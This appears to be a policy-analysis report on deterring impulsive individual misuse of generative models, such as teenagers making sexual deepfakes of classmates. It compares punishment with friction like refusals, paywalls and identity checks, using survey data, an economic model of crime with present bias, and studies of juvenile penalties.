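# Deterring misuse of generative models by individual users: consequences compared with friction

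## Who misuses generative models on impulse, and what can be done about it?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Most requests are harmless, but some users ask for a fake nude of someone they know, an essay to submit as their own, a picture that will frighten a relative, or code to break into an account. Many of these people are young, work alone and have no technical training. Schools, courts and AI companies have two broad ways to stop them. They can punish misuse after it happens, by prosecution, school discipline or a ban from the service, or they can add an obstacle when the request is made, such as a refusal, a payment page, an identity check or a warning. Watermarks, hidden machine-detectable signals in generated material, fall somewhere between the two.

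Most school cases that become public involve sexual deepfakes, which are realistic generated or altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ стал новым школьным оружием. 71% дипфейков связаны с сексуальным контентом*, reports that the news site Cybernews counted 83 publicised deepfake incidents in schools, colleges and universities since January 2025. Of these, 71% involved sexual content and 57% involved fakes made by students. In a typical case, boys in Iowa used an "undressing" website on roughly 50 classmates. One of the girls eventually began attending school online, as Fowler recounts in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, a July 2026 article for the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

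### The steps of a misuse

Such a case runs from the idea, through finding a tool, the request, the output and sharing, to discovery and some response by adults.

The motive for misusing a generative model can be slight. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 24 said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. A 15-year-old boy said he did it "Just to see what it would look like." A 14-year-old wanted revenge on a bully, and others mentioned pressure from friends. Laws and school rules can prevent the act at this stage only if the person thinks of them. Some teenagers would not, because they believe that making a deepfake nude of someone else is legal, as 1 in 5 did according to Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025).

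A nudify service is an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Of the 24 makers in Thorn's survey, 71% had learned of their tools on social media and 53% through a search engine, and 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store. Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, tested how well that ban works in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). Its staff set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, ran 14 search terms in the stores and tried the first 15 apps that came up for each. The accounts could reach 135 apps that could undress a person in a photograph or put them into an explicit video. Both stores blocked the four bluntest search terms, but milder ones led to the same kind of app. Apple tightened its rules three days after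 the group asked for comment.

At the request stage, the user deals with the model and the company that runs it, and may meet a refusal (the model or its filter declines to produce what the user asked for), a payment page, an identity check or a warning. Where a service has none of these, almost nothing slows the user down. A 17-year-old in a Common Sense Media focus group spoke of "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over." The output follows almost at once, which leaves very little time to reconsider. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a Telegram room of more than 220,000 participants where a bot returned a sexual fake 5 to 7 seconds after someone uploaded a woman's photograph. Providers that watermark their images also add the watermark at this stage, without the user seeing it.

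Then the maker decides whether to show anyone. In Thorn's survey, 65% of makers had shared the image in some way, 30% had shared it with peers at school, and 27% said they had shown it to nobody. All ten perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had made images and shared them, most commonly by direct message or in private group chats. Platforms can scan for fakes and remove them when they are shared, though they have less information to act on in a private chat than in a public post.

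Discovery depends heavily on whether the person in the picture speaks up, and victims do so less often than people expect. In a Thorn survey, 62% of respondents who had not been targeted said they would tell a parent or trusted adult. Of the 82 who had been targeted, 34% had done so, and 35% had reported the user to the platform. A would-be maker may guess at the chance of being caught, and a threat has to deter through this perceived risk, which can differ from the actual risk. Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center, quoted by PBS, wants schools to explain their deepfake policies so that students do not think staff are "completely oblivious."

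The response comes last, and may be a talk with parents, a suspension, a closed account or a criminal charge. According to NTD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Cyberbullying Emerges as New Crisis for Schools Nationwide*, prosecutors charged two boys under a new state law after AI-made nudes circulated among middle-school students in Louisiana in autumn 2025, but the school had struggled to act while the images were spreading.

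The order of these steps determines whom each measure can reach. A refusal reaches everyone who makes the request to a model that refuses it. School discipline reaches only those whose image spread, whose victim or classmate spoke up, and whom an adult then identified. It mostly misses those who kept the image to themselves. Punishment can still prevent an act at the first step through deterrence, meaning that people refrain because they expect to be punished. For that to happen, they must have the punishment in mind during the minute or two between the wish and the upload.

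### Hoaxes, coursework and amateur hacking

Pranks and hoaxes follow the same steps. In October 2025, police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned about a trend of teenagers sending their parents AI-made pictures of a homeless man inside the family home, and alarmed parents called the police. *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) describes students making fake videos and images of educators as well as of one another. There is less basis for refusing prank requests than requests for nudes, because a picture of a stranger in a kitchen is an innocent request and the harm comes from what the sender says about it.

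Dishonest coursework is even harder to catch when the student makes the request, because a chatbot has trouble telling cheating from permitted use. *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI* (DeJager, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a student pastes a prompt into a chatbot and gets back a finished five-paragraph essay. The College Board, which runs the SAT university-entrance test, estimated that 84% of the high-school students it surveyed had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025, a figure that includes both permitted use and cheating. But students must hand the work to a teacher, so someone who might notice the cheating always sees it, which may not be true of a deepfake shared in a group chat.

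Amateur hacking is the rarest of the four and the least impulsive. In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16. Police suspected them of using a program written with ChatGPT's help to break into the systems of the phone company Rakuten Mobile, and of reselling the phone lines they obtained. The boys were as young as the deepfake makers in Thorn's survey, but their alleged scheme involved planning and a buyer.

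### How many people do this

Thorn's 24 makers are 2% of its sample. Even if the 1,200 respondents had been a perfect random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3%. The details about makers are much less precise. A figure of 70% among 24 people is compatible with a true share of anything from about half to about 84%. That is enough to say that app stores are a common route, but not enough to rank them against social media. Thorn calls this part of the data "directional."

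Self-reporting also introduces a bias that a larger sample would not remove. Respondents have reason to hide an act that most of them believe is illegal, so 2% is more likely too low than too high, though a few teenagers may have claimed it as a joke. Thorn also asked about other people, which is easier to answer honestly, and 12% said they personally knew someone who had used the technology to make or pass on deepfake nudes of minors. Both figures could be right, since many classmates may know the same boy.

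Newer surveys give higher figures, mostly because their questions cover something different. Common Sense Media polled 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 8% had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). That category is wider than nudes of other real people, so the difference between 2% and 8% doesn't measure growth. Supreet Mann, who led the research, thinks the answers may understate how often this happens, and teenagers in later focus groups said the numbers matched what they saw or seemed low.

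The highest figure comes from Steel (2026), *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, which surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. According to its results section, 55.3% had used a nudification tool to create at least one image of themselves. The sample may not be representative, because parents could read the questions before consenting and only 967 of the 9,098 who saw the form agreed. In the same survey, 36.3% said that someone had made such an image of them without consent, whereas Thorn had found 6% only three months earlier. The true rate is unlikely to have risen that much in three months, so the levels in Steel's survey are a poor guide to teenagers in general. The survey is more useful for showing how often teenagers used these tools. Most use was exploratory, and few teenagers made a habit of it.

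Counts from schools measure only what staff hear about. Schools Week reports a poll by the survey service Teacher Tapp in which 23% of secondary teachers in England knew of a pupil at their school who had made an AI sexual image of a classmate. Dozens of teachers can hear about the same incident, while other incidents never reach staff. In the United States, Education Week (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders in September 2024, and 67% believed that a deepfake had misled their students. In November, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) presented a newer Education Week survey, which found that many educators are not well versed in the risk of deepfakes. Staff who do not know what to look for will miss cases, which lowers both the counts and the chance of catching whoever made the images.

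UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had said that someone turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries, it was about one child in 25. The makers include adults, so the figure shows the scale of the harm but is weak evidence of how many teenagers cause it. Taken together, the surveys suggest that a few teenagers in every hundred have made a sexual fake, enough for most secondary schools to have at least one.

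### Consequences, friction and two kinds of user

Here, a consequence is a penalty that other people impose after the act because they have learned of it and know, or think they know, who did it. Friction is anything that requires time, effort, money or exposure from a person before or during the act, whether or not anyone is punished. Examples include a blocked search term and a form that requires a credit card.

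Consequences and friction are likely to affect impulsive and committed users differently. An impulsive user acts on a passing wish with little planning and gives little weight to delayed consequences. Many impulsive users are adolescents, but an adult may also act this way for an evening after a bad breakup. A committed user plans the misuse and will spend time or money to get around an obstacle, as the Tokyo boys appear to have done. These labels describe a person's state at the time of the act, and someone who starts out curious can become committed after being refused.

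None of the surveys cited here measures how many makers act on impulse. The evidence is indirect and comes from the exploratory use in Steel's data, the curiosity in Thorn's, and focus-group comments about how easy misuse is. According to a summary in Spreaker's *Snap Deepfake Study and Safe AI Guidance*, 35% of young deepfake makers in a global study by the social-media company Snap made them for harmful reasons. That figure doesn't show how many acted on impulse, because people can make deepfakes impulsively or plan them in advance whether they intend harm or a joke.

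### What the word "friction" covers

Writers often classify every technical safeguard as friction. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) define friction as any minor obstacle that a person must overcome to do the unwanted thing, and they include watermarks that trace the maker. They concede that determined users will get around friction, but argue that the extra effort will deter "the vast majority of users", who make harmful content casually. They offer no measurement of this, and the argument does not apply to watermarks, which require no extra effort from anyone.

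Refusal is the purest example of friction. It blocks the request, so the user has to rephrase it, find another tool or give up, and usually nobody else learns of the attempt. If refusals reduce misuse, they do so by making it harder rather than by making users fear consequences.

Identity binding, which means tying use of a model to a verified person by payment card, phone number, identity document or age check, both adds friction and makes users easier to trace. Paywalls do the same, because entering card details takes a minute, costs money and leaves a name. When misuse falls after a company introduces such a check, the cause could be the delay or the fear of being found, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. A box that only asks for a date of birth does little to slow users down or identify them. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 47% of 1,003 American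 minors said they had used a platform before reaching its minimum age, and 63% of those had misstated their age.

A watermark may raise a user's chance of being traced but doesn't slow the user down, so it belongs with consequences rather than friction. Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors distinguish a mark that identifies a file as AI-generated from one that identifies the user who made it, and only the second can lead to a person. Even that mark deters misuse only if the user knows about it, the signal survives, and somebody reads it and acts on the result. Relying on watermarks as a deterrent also conflicts somewhat with the co-authors' own case against suing users, who in their view are hard to identify and usually have no money to pay damages. A watermark could solve the first problem but not the second, so any consequences for a 15-year-old would have to come from parents, the school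 or the police.

| Measure | Step where it acts | Does it slow the user? | Does it add a risk of being traced or punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing apps, blocking search terms | Finding a tool | Yes | No |
| Paywall | Before the request or the output | Yes | Yes, through the payment record |
| Identity check | Before the request | Yes | Yes, if it verifies a real person |
| Warning | Request | For a few seconds | Only in the user's mind, unless someone is watching |
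| Refusal | Request | Yes | Rarely |
| Watermark | Output, with any effect after sharing | No | Possibly, if it leads to an account |
| Account ban | Response | Yes, at the next attempt | It is a punishment |
| School discipline, prosecution | Response | No | They are the punishment |

Account bans are both a consequence and a form of friction. A ban punishes past misuse and makes further misuse harder, and how much harder depends on how long it takes to open a new account.

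## Why might an impulsive person respond differently to a threat and to an obstacle?

A punishment comes later, if at all, while an obstacle takes extra time or effort immediately and on every attempt. An economic model of crime, with one addition from psychology, shows how much these differences in timing and certainty can matter.

### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968) treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. On this view, offenders want much the same things as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker doesn't assume that they know the true odds or calculate quickly.

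Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, give the model in its simplest form. Call the benefit of the act b, the chance of punishment p and the size of the punishment S, and measure b and S in the same units. The person acts if

b > p × S

Suppose that making a sexual deepfake of a classmate is worth 10 to a boy, that he thinks he has a 2% chance of being punished, and that the punishment would feel like a loss of 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) His expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than the 10 he would gain, so he refrains.

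In the simple model, deterrence depends only on the product of p, the chance of being caught, and S, the size of the penalty. A 1% chance of losing 2,000 deters exactly as well as a 4% chance of losing 500. Becker concluded that, because catching offenders takes police and courts, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them very harshly. He thought that real offenders respond more to p than to S, which would rule that policy out, but the model doesn't explain why they would.

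### Adding impatience and friction

Unlike most people, the boy in the example is perfectly patient, so a punishment next month matters as much to him as one today. Banfield (1977) writes in *Present Orientedness and Crime* that political philosophers since the seventeenth century have blamed crime on a bias toward present satisfactions, which Hume called a "natural infirmity" of all men.

Economists such as Laibson (2018) call this present bias, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person counts whatever happens now at full value and multiplies everything later by a factor β (beta), which is below 1. The full formula also has a second factor, δ (delta), which shrinks payoffs a little more for each further period of waiting:

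value today = payoff now + β × (δ × payoff next period + δ² × payoff in the period after + …)

Friehe and Mungan (2024), in *Inmate Assistance Programs*, build this into a model of crime and set δ to 1, so all future consequences are discounted by β alone, however distant they are. The benefit of the offence comes now and the punishment later, so the person acts if b > β × p × S. If the boy's β is 0.3, a threat that should weigh 20 weighs only 0.3 × 20 = 6. He makes the image because 6 is less than the benefit of 10.

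He may not have expected to do it. If asked on Monday whether he would do it on Friday, he discounts both the benefit and the punishment by β, because both lie in the future. He compares 3 with 6 and sincerely says he wouldn't. On Friday evening the benefit is immediate, so he compares 10 with 6. *Present Bias and Criminal Law* describes the same pattern in offenders who give in to immediate temptations they would never have planned to act on. A pledge that a student signs in a school assembly is therefore weak evidence of what he will do later, when the benefit is immediate.

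Now add friction, with a cost f. This cost is immediate and certain, so neither β nor p reduces it. He acts if

b − f > β × p × S

With f = 5, the act is worth only 5 to the boy, so the threat, which still weighs 6, is now enough to stop him. Friction alone would not have stopped him. If he thought he had no chance of being caught, the right-hand side would be zero and he would put up with the obstacle for a net gain of 5.

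The formula also shows how much extra severity matches one extra unit of friction. Adding one unit of f lowers the left side by 1, and raising the right side by 1 requires increasing S by 1/(β × p). That is 1/(0.3 × 0.02), or about 167, for the impulsive boy and 1/0.02 = 50 for a patient person. Stopping the boy by severity alone would require raising the punishment from 1,000 to about 1,667, whereas friction of 4 would stop him with the punishment still at 1,000.

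Most of that advantage comes from the low chance of being caught. Impatience multiplies it by a little over three, but even a perfectly patient person gives one unit of friction as much weight as 50 units of punishment. If p were 50%, those weights would drop to about 7 for the impulsive person and 2 for the patient one. The figure of 167 can't guide policy because its inputs are invented, and a real figure would require some way to compare the nuisance of a card form with the misery of a suspension. The inequality also leaves out that friction burdens everyone who uses the service, including people with innocent requests, while only those who are caught face S.

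### Delaying the benefit, or speeding up the punishment

*Present Bias and Criminal Law* describes how the law can use present bias to deter crime, either by making the costs of crime immediate or by delaying its benefits. For image generators, the effect of a delay depends on when it comes. If the boy has to make his request today and receives the picture tomorrow, he compares a benefit of 3 with a cost of 6 and doesn't bother, even though nobody has added a fee or a penalty. If the service instead tells him to come back tomorrow to make the request, he will then be comparing 10 with 6 again, and he will go ahead unless the wish has faded.

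Quicker punishment should help only if it is quick enough to feel like part of the present. With δ at 1, cutting a school's response time from a month to a week changes nothing. Dušek and Traxler (2024) found that speeding tickets caused a strong and lasting fall in speeding, but how quickly the punishment came made no robust difference. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, because they explain the result by what drivers learn from a ticket.

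Other evidence is harder to reconcile with simple present bias. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* reports an experiment in which immediate punishment and the longest possible delay deterred equally well. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, suggest that a delay might not soften a penalty because waiting for punishment is unpleasant in itself, so people may prefer to get it over with. A person would feel this dread in the present, but only if they already had the punishment in mind.

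Students seem to discount delayed consequences steeply when they answer questions on paper. In *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*, 478 undergraduates read a scenario about drunk driving in which the gains and losses arrived at five times, from the same night to ten years later. Their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the first stretch of delay matters most, and this effect seemed to be separate from that of the risk of detection. However, the students were only imagining the drive and faced no real consequences.

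### Why certainty might still matter more than severity

Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment, and most criminologists have agreed. In the review *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, but describes the effects of deterrence as weak overall. Present bias doesn't explain why certainty would matter more than severity without some further assumption. In β × p × S, the present-bias factor β multiplies both the probability of punishment p and its severity S, so a 10% rise in either has the same effect.

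Becker suggested that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity because they like risk. Someone who enjoys a gamble will mind a rare, heavy penalty less than a frequent, light one, even if the average penalty is the same. Mungan and Klick find this assumption troubling because most people avoid risk in financial decisions, so offenders would have to differ from everyone else. They show that other assumptions could also explain the pattern.

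One reason is that making a punishment more severe brings diminishing returns. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) estimated this effect from a 2006 mass pardon in Italy that freed more than 20,000 prisoners. Anyone who reoffended had to serve the pardoned remainder on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when they had first entered prison. Reoffending fell as this penalty grew, and Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculated from the pattern that offenders give a year in prison about a quarter less weight for every year it lies ahead. At that rate, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only 22% worse, because the added years don't begin for five years, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it 5% worse. Doubling the chance of either sentence doubles the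 expected punishment.

These were adults with an average age of 38, and the argument depends on long sentences, so it applies little to school discipline, where the second week of a suspension directly follows the first. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* would be a closer comparison for teenagers, because its abstract makes the same point about young offenders, that longer sentences make crime substantially less attractive only to people who are fairly patient.

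People may also treat a small risk as no risk at all. Tyler mentions a suggestion that the chance of punishment has little or no effect until it reaches about 30%. If that were right, no penalty could stop the boy who sees a 2% chance of being caught, and neither could doubling that chance to 4%. Only a large increase in certainty could deter him.

For teenagers, the most plausible explanation is shame. If being found out is painful whatever the penalty, the expected loss becomes p × (S + shame). Say that 700 of the boy's 1,000 is the humiliation of his parents and classmates knowing, and 300 is the suspension. Doubling the suspension raises the expected loss from 20 to 26, before any discounting, while doubling the chance of discovery raises it to 40. Mungan and Klick call the loss from being found out stigma, and expect it to matter less to people who already have a criminal record, because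 they have already suffered most of it. Discovery can also take away the benefit, for example if a parent deletes the image, and a harsher penalty doesn't take away any more of it.

Mungan and Klick also think the evidence for Beccaria's claim is weaker than its reputation suggests. An often-cited California study used offenders' past convictions and sentences to infer what they expected, then compared the effects of certainty and severity in different units. Mungan and Klick don't reject the claim, but they would like better tests of it.

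### What the developmental account adds

This report has so far treated β as a fixed trait of a person, but developmental psychologists would expect it to change with age and situation. Their best-known explanation of adolescent risk-taking is the dual-systems model, associated with Laurence Steinberg. As *Are Mid-Adolescents Prone to Risky Decisions?* summarises it, the brain system that drives people toward rewards matures early, while the system that restrains them matures gradually.

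On this account, teenagers judge risk reasonably well. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports that their logical reasoning is comparable to adults' by age 15, but that impulse control and resistance to peers continue to develop into young adulthood. In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but the ability to hold back in exciting or emotional situations did not until after 18. In the model, a 16-year-old can know p and S as well as his father does and still have a lower β. Teaching him about the penalties would correct his beliefs without making him more patient.

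Adolescents' risk-taking also depends on who is with them. In a simulated driving task reviewed in *The developing adolescent brain* (Blakemore, 2026), adolescents took no more risks than adults when they were alone. With friends present, the adolescents drove more riskily, while the adults' driving didn't change. In another experiment, 14-year-olds took fewer risks with their mother in the room than when alone. Other teenagers' opinions particularly influence young adolescents. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues, 2015), 563 people rated the riskiness of everyday situations, saw other people's ratings and then rated the situations again. Only the young adolescents moved further toward teenagers' ratings than toward adults' ratings.

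This makes the account harder to apply to deepfakes than it may seem. It describes a boy whose friends are leaning over his phone, but a boy alone in his bedroom is closer to the solitary driver, who performed like an adult. Being alone for a long time may have its own effect, though. After Blakemore and her colleagues left 16- to 19-year-olds alone in a room for three to four hours, the teenagers pursued rewards faster and judged hazards less risky. Access to phones and social media partly offset both changes, and most teenagers at home have a phone.

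### Do adolescents weigh the costs after all?

Blakemore offers another reading of the peer effect, in which giving in to friends is "socially rational". A teenager who refuses to join in may lose his place in the group that same afternoon, while legal trouble is distant and uncertain. He is weighing consequences, including a large and immediate one that adults overlook. If so, threats of punishment are weak because the nearer threat of exclusion outweighs them. An obstacle might then have a further advantage, because a boy can tell his friends "the app wouldn't let me" without losing face. This last point is a conjecture that none of these experiments tested.

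Other researchers give more credit to deliberate choice. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* argues that adolescents can recognise risks and that conscious decisions play a pivotal role in their behaviour. They can hold back, but it takes them more effort than adults. Loughran and colleagues found that the threat of punishment affects even serious young offenders, since those who thought arrest more likely offended less. That is compatible with a low β but not with a β of zero, which would give future punishment no weight at all, so the disagreement is largely about how low β falls and how often.

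The answer probably depends on the act. Tyler concludes that deterrence works on economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not on expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. The Tokyo teenagers accused of reselling phone lines would have had an economic motive, while a boy who makes a fake nude to get back at a bully would be acting expressively or in the heat of the moment.

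The developmental evidence also has limits. Blakemore points out that laboratory tasks lack the stresses of real situations, that most participants come from rich Western countries, and that they differ from the young people who end up in court. The eleven-country study partly addresses the second objection, but it compared people of different ages at one time and didn't follow anyone as they grew up. Individuals also vary a great deal around the average. An account of how nearly every teenager develops can't by itself explain why only a few of them make deepfakes. Differences in b, in what they think is wrong and in which tools they have come across must explain much of the difference in behavior.

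### What the model predicts

The smallest obstacle that will stop someone is b − β × p × S, the benefit he expects from misuse minus the discounted expected penalty. The table calculates this for four invented users, with p and S as before.

| User | Benefit (b) | Threat as felt (β × p × S) | Friction needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, mild wish | 10 | 20 | None |
| Impulsive, mild wish | 10 | 6 | 4 |
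| Impulsive, wish already fading | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Committed and patient | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Friction should therefore work best on weak wishes. In the model, f is the same for everyone, so impulsive people find obstacles no more annoying than others do. They differ in that threats leave many of their weak wishes unchecked, and a small obstacle can stop a weak wish.

An obstacle should also work on wishes that pass. If the boy's anger cools within half an hour and b drops from 10 to 5, the same threat is then enough to stop him, so the obstacle only has to delay him until that happens. If the wish returns every evening, the obstacle has to delay him each time.

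Committed users will probably get past the friction. The table may even understate how easily they do, because a workaround often takes effort only once. Someone who spends an afternoon learning to run an unrestricted model on his own computer, and then makes fifty images, has spent a fiftieth of that afternoon on each.

Finally, friction should fail where a free substitute is easy to find, because a user who can choose between tools faces only the friction of the easiest one. If one chatbot refuses and the user can find an equally good app with a single search, f is close to zero however firmly the chatbot refuses. Becker's model allows for this, since the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the punishments for competing offences, and he cited evidence that offenders do switch. How often people switch tools after meeting a small obstacle would have to be measured.

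It would count against the model if a short delay stopped practised users as often as curious ones, or if misuse fell as much where a free alternative was one tap away as where there was none. A company's count of blocked requests isn't enough to test this, because the company can't tell from its records whether a user gave up or went elsewhere.

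## Do harsher penalties deter adolescents?

When a new kind of misuse alarms the public, legislators can raise the penalty with a single vote, which is far easier than catching more offenders. In the model, this raises S and leaves p unchanged. It is hard to tell whether this works by comparing states or years, because governments often toughen the law when crime is already rising. Harsh penalties would then coincide with high crime even if they worked.

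The age at which adult criminal law begins offers a way around this problem. In most American states, a juvenile court handles a burglary committed the day before the offender turns 18, and an adult court handles one committed a day later. The expected penalty jumps overnight, but the offender's self-control hardly changes. If harsher penalties deter, offending should drop abruptly at 18, in addition to any gradual decline that comes with growing up.

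Penalties can also reduce crime through incapacitation, which doesn't depend on fear. Someone in a cell can't burgle houses. General deterrence discourages people who see a threat or see others punished, while specific deterrence discourages the person who was punished. If 18-year-olds commit fewer crimes where adult sentences are long, any of these three effects could be the reason. Incapacitation is less likely to reduce misuse of generative models, since a suspended pupil or a boy on probation usually still has his phone.

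### Turning 18 in Florida

Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, followed 64,073 people whom Florida police had arrested at least once before the age of 17. (The paper is a later version of *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*.) They recorded each person's first arrest after turning 17 for a serious crime such as robbery, burglary or car theft. They stopped counting people after that arrest, so time in custody following it could not lower the figures. The figures therefore measure general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment alone.

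Penalties became much harsher at 18. The chance that an arrest would end in a sentence to jail or state prison rose from about 3% to 17%. Lee and McCrary estimated the expected time in custody at 63 days for a juvenile and 207 days for an adult, an increase of about 230%. Yet the odds of arrest fell by only about 2% (0.018 on the log-odds scale), too little to distinguish from no change. Their data rule out a fall of 11% or more.

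Arrest counts could mislead if, for example, police send a 17-year-old home with a warning but arrest an 18-year-old for the same thing. Arrests would then tend to rise at the 18th birthday and could hide a real fall in offending. Lee and McCrary tried to avoid this by counting only serious crimes, which officers are unlikely to overlook, and by studying people who already had an arrest on file. The economist Randi Hjalmarsson instead used a survey in which about 9,000 young Americans reported their own crimes. As Roodman (2017) recounts in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, only thefts of $50 or less fell noticeably when respondents reached the age of majority, and even that drop could easily have been chance.

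To estimate how much arrests should fall at 18, Lee and McCrary extended Becker's model to cover decisions over time. Each day a person meets an opportunity for crime, some better than others, and takes it if the gain outweighs the risk of losing weeks or months of freedom. The model predicts that a patient offender, who values next year 95% as much as this year, would cut his odds of arrest by about 94% on turning 18.

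The boy in the earlier example should have stopped too, because a 230% increase in his penalty raises the threat he feels from 6 to nearly 20, twice what he would gain. So the simplest form of present bias, which shrinks all future penalties by the same factor, doesn't explain the Florida result. Even to get a fall as large as 11%, Lee and McCrary had to assume someone who values each day at only 71% of the day before it. To that person, a day in custody a week from now counts for about 9% of a day in custody today, and the later months of a sentence count for almost nothing.

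Few people can be that impatient about everything. Lee and McCrary acknowledge that offenders may instead greatly underestimate the risks, or that a different model of impatience may fit better. Someone who never thought about punishment would also behave the same way at 17 and at 18. The birthday comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but all of them imply that a longer sentence will do little to deter offenders.

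Economists summarise such results as an elasticity, here the percentage change in crime when sentences become 1% longer. Lee and McCrary conclude that the elasticity for young offenders is no stronger than -0.13, so 10% longer sentences would reduce offending by at most 1.3%. This limit depends on their model and on the assumption that lucrative opportunities for crime are rarer than less lucrative ones.

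### Prosecuting 14-year-olds in Denmark

Until July 2010, Denmark did not prosecute children under 15, and social services dealt with those who broke the law. The government then lowered the age to 14, and a new government raised it back to 15 after 20 months. Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*, used national registers covering 162,959 young people to compare crime among 14-year-olds before, during and after the reform. They found no evidence that it reduced offending. Recorded crime among 14-year-olds rose, most clearly among those who had offended before. They found no effect on crime among 13- and 15-year-olds, whose legal position stayed the same.

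Most of the offences affected by this reform were minor, so they are closer to the misuse of an image generator than armed robbery in Florida is. An earlier working paper by Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2017), also called *Lowering the minimum age of criminal responsibility*, reports that shoplifting made up 26% of the offences that 14-year-olds committed during the reform. It also reports that 71% of the 2011 cases that ended in a conviction led to a fine and 2% to a prison sentence. For most of these children, the reform meant going to court instead of seeing a social worker, and getting a criminal record.

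It is also unlikely that nobody had heard of the reform. National newspapers mentioned the age of criminal responsibility more than 300 times in the year before it took effect. Few 14-year-olds read newspapers, but social studies classes also covered the subject, and police visited schools to help prevent youth crime.

The evidence that crime did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it rose. The working paper estimates an increase of about 10% that could be due to chance, whereas the 2025 article calls the increase important. Changes in record-keeping don't obviously explain the increase, because the law already required police to record penal code offences by children too young to prosecute.

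The reform may also have increased the severity of penalties less than the politicians intended. Social services could already require supervised activities and, in the worst cases, place a child away from home, which some families might fear more than a fine. The Danish result is therefore good evidence about bringing minor offenders into the criminal courts, but weaker evidence about harsher penalties.

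### Evidence that harsher penalties do deter

Levitt's *Juvenile Crime and Punishment* (1997, published in a journal in 1998) came to the opposite conclusion from state data for 1978 to 1993. Juvenile arrests for violent crime rose by 79% over those years, compared with 31% for adults. According to *Juvenile Crime Rates are Related to Punishment* (1998), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, juvenile and adult punishments were about equally severe in 1978 by one crude measure, the number of people in custody per violent crime. By 1993, the juvenile figure was half the adult one. Levitt calculated that this change could account for 60% of the difference between juvenile and adult growth in violent crime.

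Levitt also looked at what happened when young people came of age. As a group reached adulthood, violent crime fell by nearly 4% in the states whose juvenile courts were most lenient compared with their adult courts, and rose by 23% in states that were relatively harsh on juveniles. Lee and McCrary calculate that Levitt's results imply an elasticity of about -0.40 for violent crime, three times the upper limit they found in Florida.

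Part of the gap may come from incapacitation. Levitt used yearly figures, and a state that locks up more 18-year-olds has fewer of them free to commit crimes that year. He thought the changes at adulthood were sharp enough to show deterrence as well. But the Florida records show that incapacitation also works quickly. About 20% of people arrested just before turning 18 were arrested again within 30 days, compared with about 10% of those arrested just after. Lee and McCrary attribute the difference mainly to adults staying in custody longer.

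Levitt's measure of punishment has another weakness. The number of juveniles in custody rises when sentences get longer, but it also rises when police catch more offenders. Arora (2018), in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, points out that Levitt's results could therefore reflect greater certainty of arrest rather than more severe punishment.

Arora has a better case for deterrence by severity. It treats crime as a possible career, in which a teenager in a gang gains skills and contacts that make later crimes pay more. These are worth less when adult penalties are close, so some teenagers may leave the gang well before the age at which those penalties begin. When a state raises that age from 17 to 18, teenagers have another year of mild penalties ahead, and staying becomes more attractive. On this theory, crime should rise among 14- and 15-year-olds, even though the penalties for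 their own age haven't changed. A test only for a sudden drop in crime at the age when adult penalties begin would miss this effect.

Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island had all raised the age limit for juvenile status. Arora compared them with other states, and compared affected age groups with unaffected ones. Arrests of people aged 13 to 16 rose for crimes linked to street gangs, including robbery, burglary and drug offences. Across the juvenile ages, arrests for these crimes rose by more than 15% of their average level. Arrests of 17-year-olds didn't rise consistently, perhaps because police recorded fewer of their offences once the law treated them as juveniles. Incapacitation can't explain the increase among younger teenagers, since they faced the same sentences before and after the change.

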